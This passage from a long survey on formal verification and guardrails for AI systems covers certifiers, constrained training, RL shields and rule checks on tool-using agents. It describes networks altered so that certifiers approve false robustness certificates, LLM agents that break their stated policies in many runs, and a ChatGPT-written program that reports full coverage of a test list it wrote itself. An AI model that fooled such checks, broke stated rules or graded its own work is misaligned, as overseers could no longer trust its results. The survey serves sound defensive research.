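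Szász and colleagues offer no verifier that avoids the problem. They expect that such a verifier would need strong assumptions about the computer, such as a fixed and known order of operations. Converting the network to integers avoids the dependence on order, but verifying integer networks requires different tools.

Those networks were sabotaged, so the experiment doesn't show whether rounding matters for ordinary ones. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested both kinds against an unusually careful certifier, which computes with exact fractions and has been formally proved correct. It approves an image if the top label's lead is larger than the most that lead could shrink within a given radius. Suppose "7" leads the runner-up by 3 points, and the lead can shrink by at most 8 points per unit of distance. Within a radius of 0.3 it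 can shrink by at most 2.4, so "7" still wins and the certifier approves the image. The figure of 8 is normally an overestimate, and the extra margin might be enough to absorb any rounding errors.

Murray found false certificates for all three ordinary networks, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the standard radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search found none. Murray then changed the weights so that rounding errors grew about a millionfold while the network stayed almost the same in exact arithmetic. The certifier could not detect the change, and the search now found false certificates for ordinary test images.

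| Images | False certificates found, ordinary network | False certificates found, altered network | Ordinary network: certified in exact arithmetic | Ordinary network: certified with rounding included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0 | 24 | 95.7% | 95.5% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 0 | 204 | 83.7% | 82.2% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0 | 370 | 46.1% | 18.9% |

These counts are minimums, because the search could have missed some cases. The altered networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not have exposed them. Rounding therefore looks like a serious problem for anyone who accepts a stranger's network because it passed verification, though a minor one for developers who trained the network themselves.

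The last column of the table comes from Murray's certifier, which adds a bound on rounding error to the check. It rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted and takes milliseconds per image. The bound lowers the certified share slightly for digits and clothing but substantially for photographs, where measuring the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment brings the share back up to 33.0%. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks proofs, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python that nobody has formally verified, so the fourth premise also applies to the tool that checks it.

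### A proved contract and unread code

Farchi's banking study leaves a wider gap between proof and program by design. It proposes that engineers write, review and prove the specification, then let a language model generate the code, which the engineers would not read.

The specification gives every account one owner and a balance of zero or more. A transfer of amount f subtracts f from one account and adds it to another, or does nothing if the first account holds less than f. The proof is that −f and +f cancel out, so the total balance stays the same. ChatGPT turned the specification into 106 lines of Python, which grew to 265 when Farchi added scheduled transfers. The proof stayed essentially the same, since a scheduled transfer is an ordinary transfer carried out later.

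However, the proof assumes that the two accounts are different, which the published contract does not require. Suppose a customer transfers 30 from an account holding 100 to the same account. If the code reads the balance and calculates both results before saving either, it writes 70 and then 130, leaving the balance 30 too high. Farchi reports no such error, but the proof would not have prevented it.

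A check while the program runs could catch it. The generated program adds up all balances before and after each transfer and checks that the totals match. This finds errors only in situations that occur during a run, so Farchi also asked ChatGPT what a run would have to include for the rule to count as tested. The list included successful and failed transfers, different users and accounts, and several transfers in one step. The program then reported that it had covered the whole list, but ChatGPT had written the list, the program and the code that measured coverage.

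The main limit, as Farchi states, is that the proofs do not establish that the code follows the specification. That step is left to the AI. Farchi, the sole author, also wrote the specification and judged the results, and the study had no comparison group. The exact ChatGPT model is unknown. Farchi adds that rules about a constant total suit this method unusually well, and that the method may not carry over to other areas, such as security.

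### What a partial guarantee is worth

Defenders of formal methods can accept all of this and still argue that a partial guarantee rules out some failures. Andrew Dickson, a critic, gives an example in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The tool showed that bugs would not make the software fail, but it did not cover the physics of landing or a faulty transistor. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so 80% of the risk would remain even if verification worked perfectly. On the same figures, though, removing the software risk would cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%, a worthwhile reduction for a Mars mission.

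They can also reply that written assumptions are easier to test than unwritten ones, and a network trained only on examples has no document stating its assumptions. Murray knew where to look for false certificates because the certifier's proof explicitly assumed exact arithmetic, and could then measure the effect of dropping that assumption. Likewise, Farchi could spot the missing ownership rule because the contract was written down.

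A network with no constraints also rounds its numbers, misreads scenes and meets conditions that its developers never foresaw, and it has no guarantee at all. But adding a constraint can sometimes make things worse. Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly strict constraints can reduce performance. In the earlier example, CASPER's compiled rule forced the output "no ambulance" when an ambulance was behind the car. A guarantee may also lead people to watch a system less closely, which makes its gaps matter more.

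### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part approach to giving advanced AI systems very strong safety guarantees. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Supporters of this approach therefore accept that a guarantee is only as good as its model and specification. The disagreement is over whether anyone can make these good enough.

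Dickson doubts that this will happen soon. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Dickson also points out that drones don't come with proofs that they cannot crash, although such proofs would be worth a lot of money.

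A reader replies on the same page that the actual proposal was narrower, for example a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That is much more feasible, but a rule based on a list would let through any dangerous sequence that nobody had listed. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can include probabilities, so the programme doesn't require a failure rate of zero. This corrects Dickson's description, but the main difficulty remains because the calculated probability also depends on the world model.

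There is more agreement about software. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, supports using AI to write formally verified programs, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In the comments, one reader dismissed useful world models of this kind as infeasible, while another thought the plan for securing software was worth saving. Proofs have become easier to produce since the proposal appeared. Murray, for example, developed the Rocq proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT. Easier proofs help with the verifier but do little to show that a world model is accurate.

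The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants. It says that formal verification gives "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but that current models and methods do not allow strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. It still recommends the research, including work on guarantees that cover only some parts of a system. Bengio, Russell and Dalrymple contributed to the document, so critics are not the only ones who acknowledge these limits.

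Marra and colleagues, writing in November 2026 after a workshop of neurosymbolic researchers, similarly argue that a guarantee applies to what the user wants only if the specification captures it faithfully and the model's computations respect the meaning of the symbols. Where full certification is infeasible, they suggest bounds on probabilities, guarantees for single components, or guarantees that hold only under stated operating conditions. The open problems they list include working out when guarantees for the components add up to a guarantee for the whole system.

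### What the incompleteness result proves

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that some limits on verification would remain even with unlimited computing power. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, but a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print them.

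Let P(x) mean that x, a record of an AI system's input, output and policy, complies with the policy, and let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x. Hasan proves that for any fixed, sound proof system, there is a threshold for n above which the system can prove no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". If it could, a program could search all possible proofs, stop at the first one that establishes such a statement for a given n, and print the x in it. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log n digits to write. For large n the program is shorter than n, so K(x) is less than n, which contradicts the proved statement.

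This argument is correct, but the difficulty comes entirely from the claim about complexity in the second half of the statement. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a fixed proof system cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above a certain threshold. It therefore cannot prove that a string x both exceeds that threshold and complies with the policy.

Hasan then concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records above a given complexity. This does not follow, because certifying a record requires a proof of P(x), not of K(x) > n. The conclusion is false for ordinary rules. Suppose a guardrail rejects payments above 100, and a payment of 40 has a million random characters in its memo field. The record is extremely complex, but comparing 40 with 100 is enough to show that it complies. If a program can decide whether a record obeys a rule, running that program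 proves compliance for every compliant record, however complex.

Incompleteness matters for rules that no program can decide, such as "this code will never delete the customer database" when applied to arbitrary programs. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no sound verifier can certify every program that obeys this rule. A practical verifier must therefore reject some safe programs or fail to reach an answer on them.

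Hasan recommends attaching a separate proof of compliance to each output. This is reasonable, but it conflicts with the paper's broader conclusion, because the fixed program that would check those proofs is a verifier by the paper's definition.

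## Experiments on prediction, driving and simulated agents

To find out whether a constraint makes a system more accurate or less dangerous, researchers run the same system with and without it, because a proof that every output obeys a rule may not show either. For predictors, they usually count correct labels and broken rules. For simulated agents, they can also count crashes and falls, which are closer to the harms that safety claims are about.

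### The semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, introduced what became the standard training penalty. The semantic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to combinations of labels that fit the rule:

L = −log Σ P(x)

The sum runs over every combination x that fits the rule. P(x) is the product of the network's probabilities for the individual labels in x, which treats the labels as independent.

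In the earlier car example, the network gives an image a probability of 0.2 for "pedestrian" and 0.9 for "red light". If the correct action is "stop", three combinations fit: a red light alone (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), a pedestrian alone (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), and both (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18). Their probabilities add up to 0.92, so the loss is −log 0.92, or about 0.08. If the correct action is "go", the image must contain neither, which has a probability of 0.08, so the loss is about 2.53. Training therefore changes the network much more in the second case.

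The developer needs to know the right action for each image, but not whether the image shows a pedestrian, so any combination of concepts that leads to the right action lowers the loss. In this example, the correct action is "stop" and the network's score for "red light" is already high. Raising that score by 0.01 lowers the loss about eight times as much as raising the score for "pedestrian" by 0.01. Training on this image therefore mostly raises the "red light" score, even if the light was green and the car should have stopped for a person.

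A network can also reach a semantic loss of zero while using only one of the combinations that a rule allows. Mendez-Lucero, Bojorquez Gallardo and Belle (2024) tested this in *Semantic Objective Functions* with the rule that exactly one of two statements is true. Their model initially put nearly all its probability on one of the two allowed cases. After 2,000 training steps with the semantic loss, its distance from an even split was still about 4.0, where 0 is a perfect match. With a penalty that measures this distance directly, the distance fell below 0.001. That penalty does better because the test measures what the penalty was built to reduce. On real roads, red lights and pedestrians are not equally common, so an even split may be the wrong target.

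The main alternative is a fuzzy-logic penalty, which treats the network's outputs as degrees of truth and replaces each logical connective with simple arithmetic. The three basic versions give different values for "pedestrian or red light" when the inputs are 0.2 and 0.9:

- Product logic gives 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.92.
- Gödel logic takes the larger value, 0.9.
- Łukasiewicz logic adds the two and caps the result at 1, so the rule counts as fully satisfied.

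The penalty is 1 minus this value. It is fast to compute, whereas the semantic loss requires weighted model counting, which can be very slow for complicated rules. However, a fuzzy penalty depends on how the rule is written. "Red light" and "red light or red light" mean the same thing, but if the first has a value of 0.9, product logic gives the second 0.99. The semantic loss is the same for all equivalent rules. Xu and colleagues had this problem with a fuzzy penalty for the rule that an image has exactly one label. One way of writing the rule always gave a value of 1 and another stayed within 0.01 of it, so the network had almost nothing to learn from.

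### What the semantic loss changed

Xu and colleagues tested their penalty on two tasks with deliberately simple networks. In one, the network had to mark the shortest path across a 4×4 grid with some connections missing. In the other, it received a person's ranking of six types of sushi and had to predict how that person would rank four more.

| Test result | Ordinary network | With semantic loss |
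|---|---|---|
| Path: single labels correct | 85.9% | 83.1% |
| Path: output is a valid path | 7.0% | 69.9% |
| Path: whole answer correct | 5.6% | 28.5% |
| Sushi: single labels correct | 75.8% | 72.4% |
| Sushi: output is a valid ranking | 2.7% | 55.3% |
| Sushi: whole answer correct | 1.0% | 13.6% |

The penalty made the labels agree with one another far more often, but slightly fewer individual labels were correct. That was worthwhile here because a path with a missing piece is useless. But 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings were still invalid, even though the test examples came from the same source as the training examples. A developer who needed valid output would have to add a layer or reject the invalid answers.

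The semantic loss also helped when labels were scarce. With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, the rule that each image has exactly one label raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. A standard penalty for indecisive predictions, which involves no symbolic rule, reached 96.3%, so most of the gain did not depend on logic. When all the training images were labelled, accuracy was about 99.3% with or without the semantic loss.

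### Requirements for road scenes

Driving data is a more demanding test. For the ROAD-R dataset of road videos, Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote requirements by hand, removed those that followed from others, and kept the 243 that the human-made labels always satisfied. Of these, 214 rule out two labels occurring together. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives two typical examples: a motorbike cannot be a bus, and a traffic light cannot turn left.

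The selection left out some rules that matter for safety or make obvious sense. "Pedestrians should cross at crossings" is not a requirement because real pedestrians don't always do so. Giunchiglia and colleagues also dropped the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, because some incorrect human labels broke it. They acknowledge that the set may be incomplete.

The violation rates given earlier for the six video models reached 99% when the models reported only labels with a score above 0.9. The rates are less serious than they sound because many of the violations, especially at this strictest threshold, are probably missing labels rather than contradictions. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly two requirements: every box drawn around an object must be labelled with an agent, such as a car, and with a location unless the agent is a traffic light. Most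 predictions broke about two requirements. All six models also produced contradictions, such as traffic lights that were both red and green.

Giunchiglia and colleagues then tried fuzzy penalties during training, corrections to the finished output, and both together. A logic solver corrected each output by searching for a permitted set of labels close to the predicted one, which took about a millisecond. The table gives the change in each model's detection score. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the ordinary models scored between 27.6 and 30.8.

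| Method | Change in score across the six models | Effect on violations |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz penalty | −0.3 to +1.4 | no significant reduction |
| Correction that changes as few labels as possible | −0.4 to −0.2 | none remain |
| Correction that prefers to change unreliable labels | 0 to +0.2 | none remain |
| Łukasiewicz penalty and the second correction | −0.2 to +1.4 | none remain |

The penalty made most of the models more accurate but not noticeably more compliant. It seems to have worked as extra training information rather than as a constraint. The corrections removed every violation and barely affected accuracy. The researchers reported the best of nine thresholds for each correction, so gains of 0.2 or less may be due to chance.

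These results don't measure harm. The requirements apply only to labels on objects the model has detected, so a model that misses a pedestrian completely violates none of them. A model could also label every pedestrian as a cyclist and still satisfy all 243 requirements. The training and test videos come from the same collection, so the results don't show how the models would perform in a different city or with a different camera. The solver guarantees that the corrected outputs contain no violations for any input, but on unfamiliar roads they could contain many more mistakes.

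### Accuracy and compliance side by side

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) states that current benchmarks report accuracy but not compliance. It also warns against using the semantic loss to measure compliance. A loss of 0.31, for instance, does not show whether a model complies well or badly relative to the data.

*A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (Dickens, Pryor and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) does report both. Its software library, NeuPSL, takes a network's predictions and searches for nearby values that satisfy the rules.

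| Task and measure of accuracy | Accuracy, network alone | Accuracy, with NeuPSL | Rules obeyed, network alone | Rules obeyed, with NeuPSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two digits: digits read correctly | 97.6% | 99.8% | 93.0% | 100% |
| Sums of two four-digit numbers: digits read correctly | 97.6% | 99.7% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Sudoku: digits read correctly | 97.6% | 99.4% | 70.2% | 100% |
| Routes on a 12×12 map: cheapest route found | 80.1% | 90.0% | 84.8% | 100% |
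| ROAD-R: detection score (F1, out of 1) | 0.457 | 0.461 | 27.5% | 100% |

The digit sums are the weakest evidence in the table, because NeuPSL is given the correct total at test time and the network alone is not. For example, if the images show 3 and 5 and the network classifies the 3 as an 8 with low confidence, NeuPSL can correct the 8 to a 3, because the total is 8 and the other digit is almost certainly a 5. This is useful whenever a trustworthy total is available, as on an invoice, but much of the improvement comes from the extra information.

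Sudoku is a fairer test because its rules apply to every puzzle and don't reveal the answers. NeuPSL obeyed the rules on every board but misread 0.6% of the handwritten clues, so some of its completed boards must have been valid solutions to the wrong puzzle. The accuracy column shows the percentage of clues read correctly, so it is not comparable with the 66% of whole boards that a solver completed correctly with CASPER, Konathala and colleagues' constraint layer.

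On the maps, results varied greatly between the five ways of splitting the data, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points for the unconstrained network. Baselines also differ between research groups. The unconstrained network here found the optimal route 80% of the time, about as often as the constrained network in Konathala and colleagues' experiments on maps of the same size (79%). The set-ups differ, but the choice of network and training procedure can evidently matter as much as the constraint.

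On ROAD-R, compliance with the requirements rose from 27.5% to 100%, while the detection score hardly changed. This agrees with what Giunchiglia and colleagues had found with different models. Dickens and colleagues ran the experiment only once, with three test videos, and do not claim that the rules improved detection. On present evidence, enforcing the requirements barely changes a driving model's accuracy.

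### Violations by simulated agents

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) ran an early comparison of methods that guarantee safety during and after training. The tasks were to balance a pendulum upright and to hold a simulated quadrotor drone steady against random disturbances. The researchers tested five learning algorithms, each from ten random starting points, with three ways of preventing unsafe actions: replacing an unsafe action with a safe one, changing it to the nearest safe one, or offering the agent only safe actions.

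The ordinary agents still broke the safety limits after their performance had levelled off, while the constrained agents never did. The theory predicts this result as long as disturbances stay within the range that the safety check assumes. The experiment was set up to meet that condition, so it did not test stronger disturbances, such as a stronger gust. Krasowski and colleagues expect their results to carry over to real machines because engineers can check a simplified model against recordings of the real system, though such a check covers only recorded behaviour.

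*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a toolkit that lets programmers add a shield to standard training software with a few lines of code. Its tests use simple grid worlds with more obvious dangers. In one test, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside a pool of lava. Agents with shields that allowed a risk of 1% or 0.1% fell in only a few times and earned high rewards early in training. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In a second test, the agent has to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. The shielded agent soon learned to do this, while the unshielded one earned little and was caught repeatedly.

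These counts measure the harm itself, at least within the simulation, so they are better evidence for safety than a count of contradictory labels. But TempestPy's companion software generates the shield's model directly from the grid world, so the model cannot be wrong. The experiments don't show how many agents would fall if the tiles were twice as slippery as the model assumed. The method also currently works only for small state spaces, and the user has to write the model for anything other than these grid worlds.

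The definition of a violation can also differ from what people would call harm. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often settle for "legal" safety, which excludes unavoidable violations that others cause. Under that definition, a self-driving car could be in a serious but unavoidable collision caused by someone else and still have no recorded violations.

### Reward gained

In several experiments, a shield made agents more useful as well as safer. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to cross a frozen lake with holes in it, where each move succeeds with a probability of 0.95. Shielded agents learned to reach the goal, while unshielded agents learned to stay near the starting point, where there were no holes. This kept the unshielded agents fairly safe but made them useless for the task. The shield let agents learn near the holes with less risk of falling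 in, though it could not remove the risk completely because moves sometimes fail.

Shields also help when data is scarce. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied agents that learn only from a fixed set of past records. With small datasets, shielded agents received higher rewards than unshielded ones, on average and in the worst 1% of cases. With large datasets, the two usually received similar rewards. Every unsafe state in these benchmarks carries a negative reward, so part of the shielded agents' advantage comes from avoiding those states.

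Krasowski and colleagues found that the effect on reward depended on the method, with replacement of unsafe actions working better on average than the other two approaches. When the agent also lost some reward each time the safety check was triggered, agents whose unsafe actions were replaced or adjusted to the nearest safe action did better than the average unconstrained agent. With adjustment, however, small numerical errors sometimes left the software unable to find a solution, and the researchers had to use a backup controller or an earlier solution. They advise against adjustment unless a suitable controller already exists.

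### Reward lost

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) shows the drawbacks most clearly. Its shield is given the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities, which it estimates while the agent trains. The researchers tested it in five simulated environments and repeated each run 100 times.

In most environments, the learned shield allowed about as many violations during training as a shield given the true probabilities. Unshielded agents generally had more. Training was still not fully safe, because the agent tried a random action in one step out of 20, even if the shield would have blocked it. The researchers chose this because the agent otherwise tended to stop exploring as soon as the shield had allowed one route, and in two environments it then missed better ones.

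Two of the environments show how much reward the finished agents gave up. In "gravity", the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into it. In "crossroads", it chooses between a safe road and a riskier one with more reward, then follows that road for 100 steps. The shield blocks an action if the estimated risk of harm within a certain number of steps is above 5%. The researchers varied the number of steps.

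| How far ahead the shield looks | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe runs | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 6 steps | 24.61 | 47.1% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 50 steps | 19.36 | 13.2% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 75 steps | 13.55 | 6.9% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 100 steps | 8.27 | 4.0% | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| 200 steps | 1.24 | 1.5% | 5.12 | 0.0% |

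The unshielded agents were penalized heavily for violations during training but still took the risks, because the rewards came more often. A shield that looked 100 steps ahead cut unsafe runs in "gravity" from 99.2% to 4.0%, but it also reduced the agent's reward by almost three quarters. Much of this loss came from uncertainty about the environment. When the shield was given the true probabilities, the agent earned 19.86, recovering about half of the lost reward, and 4.5% of runs were unsafe.

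A shield's caution can also keep an agent from finding a safer route. In a simulation of two aircraft on crossing paths, the agent with the learned shield was unsafe in 8.3% of runs, above the 5% limit that the shield applies to each action. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first finds an imperfect route and collects a lot of data about it. The shield then rates this route as safer than routes with less data, and keeps the agent on it even if a safer one exists.

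In "crossroads", a shield with a lookahead of 6, 50 or 75 steps gave the same reward and the same share of unsafe runs as no shield. The agent switched to the safe route only when the lookahead was 100 steps, the full length of the road. A developer cannot always know in advance how far ahead the danger lies, and a longer lookahead can reduce the reward. In "gravity", increasing it from 100 to 200 steps removed most of the remaining reward.

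## Experiments on AI agents that use software tools

An agent built on a language model can cancel a flight or order a drug by sending a request to a computer system. Rules for these agents are often easier to check than rules for self-driving cars. A program can read the airline's database to find out whether a passenger has already flown, whereas a car depends on a detector that sometimes misses pedestrians.

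### How a guardrail checks a tool call

A language model only produces text. To let it act, developers connect it to a program called a harness and give it a list of tools, which are functions the harness can run. When the model writes a request to cancel a ticket, for example, the harness runs the cancellation function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model has finished the task.

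The code of a symbolic guardrail runs between the request and the function. Take the rule that an agent may cancel a ticket only if the customer owns it and has not flown any part of the journey. Suppose a customer has flown from Boston to Chicago and now wants to cancel the whole return ticket:

1. The model requests a cancellation, giving the ticket number and the customer's ID.
2. The guardrail holds the request and looks up the ticket in the airline's database.
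3. It compares the ticket's owner with the customer's ID, and they match.
4. It reads the status of each flight and finds that the customer has already flown to Chicago.
5. The harness does not run the cancellation. It returns an error message that names the rule, and the model can then explain the refusal to the customer.

τ²-bench, a widely used test, includes a simulated airline whose booking software does not check the cancellation rules, although the check takes only a few lines of code. According to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the airline's policy document states twice that the software lacks this check. The rules appear only in the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives, so if the model overlooks them, the agent can cancel a ticket for a flight that has already been taken.

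### What agent benchmarks leave unstated

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University investigated how much of agent safety such checks could cover. They first searched papers from January 2022 to March 2026 and found 80 benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing agents, that covered security or safety. They then looked in each benchmark for the rules that the agent was supposed to follow.

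| What the benchmark states | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No security or safety rules | 49 | 61% |
| Only general goals | 19 | 24% |
| Verifiable rules for the agent | 5 | 6% |
| Verifiable rules for single tasks | 2 | 3% |
| Unclear | 5 | 6% |

Eighty-five percent of the benchmarks stated no verifiable requirement. AgentHarm counts it as a failure if an agent helps to forge a passport, but the agent is never told that safety comes before obedience. Another benchmark includes the instruction "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill" but does not define "unsafe". A third, for agents that handle customer relations, contains two nearly identical questions about whether a sales lead qualified. The agent was supposed to answer one and refuse the other on privacy grounds, so no single rule could have got both right.

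All five benchmarks with verifiable rules for the agent are for agents with a narrow job, such as customer service. This makes sense, because an agent with 16 airline tools can go wrong in a limited number of ways. But 20 of the 25 benchmarks for specialised agents had no such rules either. The review covers what researchers test, and a company that runs a booking agent may well have stricter written rules of its own.

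### Which requirements fit into code

Hong and colleagues then judged whether code could enforce each written requirement in three benchmarks. CAR-bench, which tests in-car voice assistants, and the airline part of τ²-bench already had written rules. The team added MedAgentBench, in which agents work with medical records, to cover a field with higher stakes. It had no safety policy, so they used GPT-5.2 and an automated hazard analysis to draft one with 88 requirements. After they removed sentences that did not govern the agent's behaviour, 126 requirements remained across the three benchmarks.

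| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable in code | Enforceable by checking a tool call's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (airline) | 51 | 42 (82%) | 34 |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 (94%) | 11 |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 (60%) | 16 |
| All | 126 | 93 (74%) | 61 |

The ownership rule for tickets is a typical input check. Most of the other enforceable requirements need something equally simple: a fixed format for the model's output, a confirmation question from the program instead of the model, or a prewritten reply. Only five of the 93, all of them medical, need code that tracks the order of events or the flow of information.

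The 74% applies to policies that already consist of fairly precise rules, and most benchmarks have no such policy. It also depends on the team's judgement. They did not build guardrails for ten of the medical requirements because these needed expert knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug. Still, the share is similar in *PROBE* (2026), a separately built flight-booking test, where code can check 16 of 20 policies. The other four need a judgement about meaning, such as whether the customer explicitly confirmed a booking. Hong and colleagues count confirmation as enforceable because the program itself can ask the customer. So whether code can enforce a rule depends partly on how engineers design the software around the model.

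Four kinds of requirement resisted enforcement:

- Persona and style: for example, a medical assistant should keep a neutral tone.
- No invented information: the agent should tell customers only what they or the tools have supplied.
- Procedure: the agent should ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip.
- Common sense: the agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and someone has to decide what counts as asking.

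Engineers can rewrite some of these rules so that code can enforce them. They could enforce the booking procedure by splitting the agent into two, one for each stage, but that means redesigning the system. For compensation, Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can check that easily, but the rule would also block compensation for a customer who asked for "something for the trouble".

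### Agents with and without guardrails

In the last part of the study, agents using GPT-4o and GPT-5, which are now well behind the best models, did the same tasks with and without guardrails. The full policy stayed in the prompt throughout, and another language model played the user. In the runs without guardrails, the checks still ran in the background and recorded what they would have blocked. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference in completed tasks at least as large as the one observed if guardrails had no effect.

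| Test and model | Runs with a violation: without → with guardrails | Tasks completed: without → with guardrails | p-value for completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% → 0% | 36% → 48% | 0.18 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% → 0% | 68% → 70% | 1.00 |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% → 0% | 59% → 72% | below 0.01 |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% → 0% | 59% → 67% | below 0.01 |
| Medical records, manipulative users, GPT-5 | 62% → 0% | not measured | – |

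Every drop in violations is statistically significant (p below 0.01), but runs with guardrails will always show 0% because the same check both blocks actions and defines violations. The table would still show 0% if a programmer had made the ownership check compare the wrong two fields.

The rates without guardrails are more informative. Agents with the rules in their instructions still broke them in at least a fifth of runs. These rates are somewhat uncertain, because the team counted a run as unsafe when the model could not supply a fact that the check needed, and could not classify a further 10% of GPT-5's airline runs. Newer models probably break fewer rules, since the rate fell from 52% with GPT-4o to 20% with GPT-5. Hong and colleagues reply that a company may be unable to accept even one leaked patient database, and that a better model only makes such an event rarer.

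CAR-bench's own score for compliance with the whole policy, which relies partly on a language model as judge, rose from 0.83 to 0.97 with guardrails (p < 0.01). The guardrails do not define this score, so it is better evidence of safer behaviour than the zeros.

Task completion doesn't have the circularity problem either, since each benchmark has its own scoring for it. The share of tasks completed rose in all four comparisons, but significantly in only two. GPT-5's gain on the 50 airline tasks is one task. The medical gain depends on which agents are used as the baseline. The 59% comes from agents with eight specific tools, which Hong and colleagues built so that they could attach guardrails. Agents with the benchmark's original general-purpose tools completed 64%, and the guarded agents' 67% is not significantly higher (p = 0.27). The experiment is therefore good evidence that simple guardrails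 do not make agents much less useful, but weaker evidence that they make agents more useful.

A gain is plausible, though. The team saw in the run records that an agent without guardrails would carry out a forbidden action and finish with the wrong result, while a blocked agent would read the error message and often try something permitted. *NOMOS* (2026) cites another experiment on the τ²-bench airline tasks in which four handwritten checks raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%.

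### From written policies to rules

Hong and colleagues wrote their guardrails by hand. Other researchers have tried to make rules easier to write. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing them, and *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses language models to translate a policy document into code. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule language that also checks proofs, in order to prove that the checking program is correct. To extend rules to matters that need judgement, *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies logical rules to facts that a language model estimates.

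| System | What decides each case | Where it relies on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec (Wang and colleagues) | Program code | Writing the rules, if people do not; reconsidering an action, if a rule calls for that |
| Translation into Cedar (Mondl and colleagues) | Program code | Writing the rules and judging whether they match the policy |
| LeanGuard (Sankar and colleagues) | Program code with a proof | Drafting the rules, which people then correct |
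| PL-Guard (Chatterji and colleagues) | Probabilistic logic | Estimating the facts in every case; helping people to write the rules |

An AgentSpec rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, one rule applies when an agent is about to transfer money. If the recipient is not a family member, the program asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action, or prompt the model to reconsider. Checking a condition takes one to three milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the 10 to 25 seconds an agent needs per task.

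Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules in three settings. In one, they gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. The paper reports a detection rate of over 90%, which fits these counts if one excludes 58 programs that did not contain the flaw the agent had been told to write. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless.

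In simulated household tasks, a robot without rules carried out up to 79% of the instructions in some hazard categories. With rules it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. A simulated car obeyed traffic law in all eight scenarios that had earlier led to violations. However, the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so the results provide little evidence about dangers that nobody had described.

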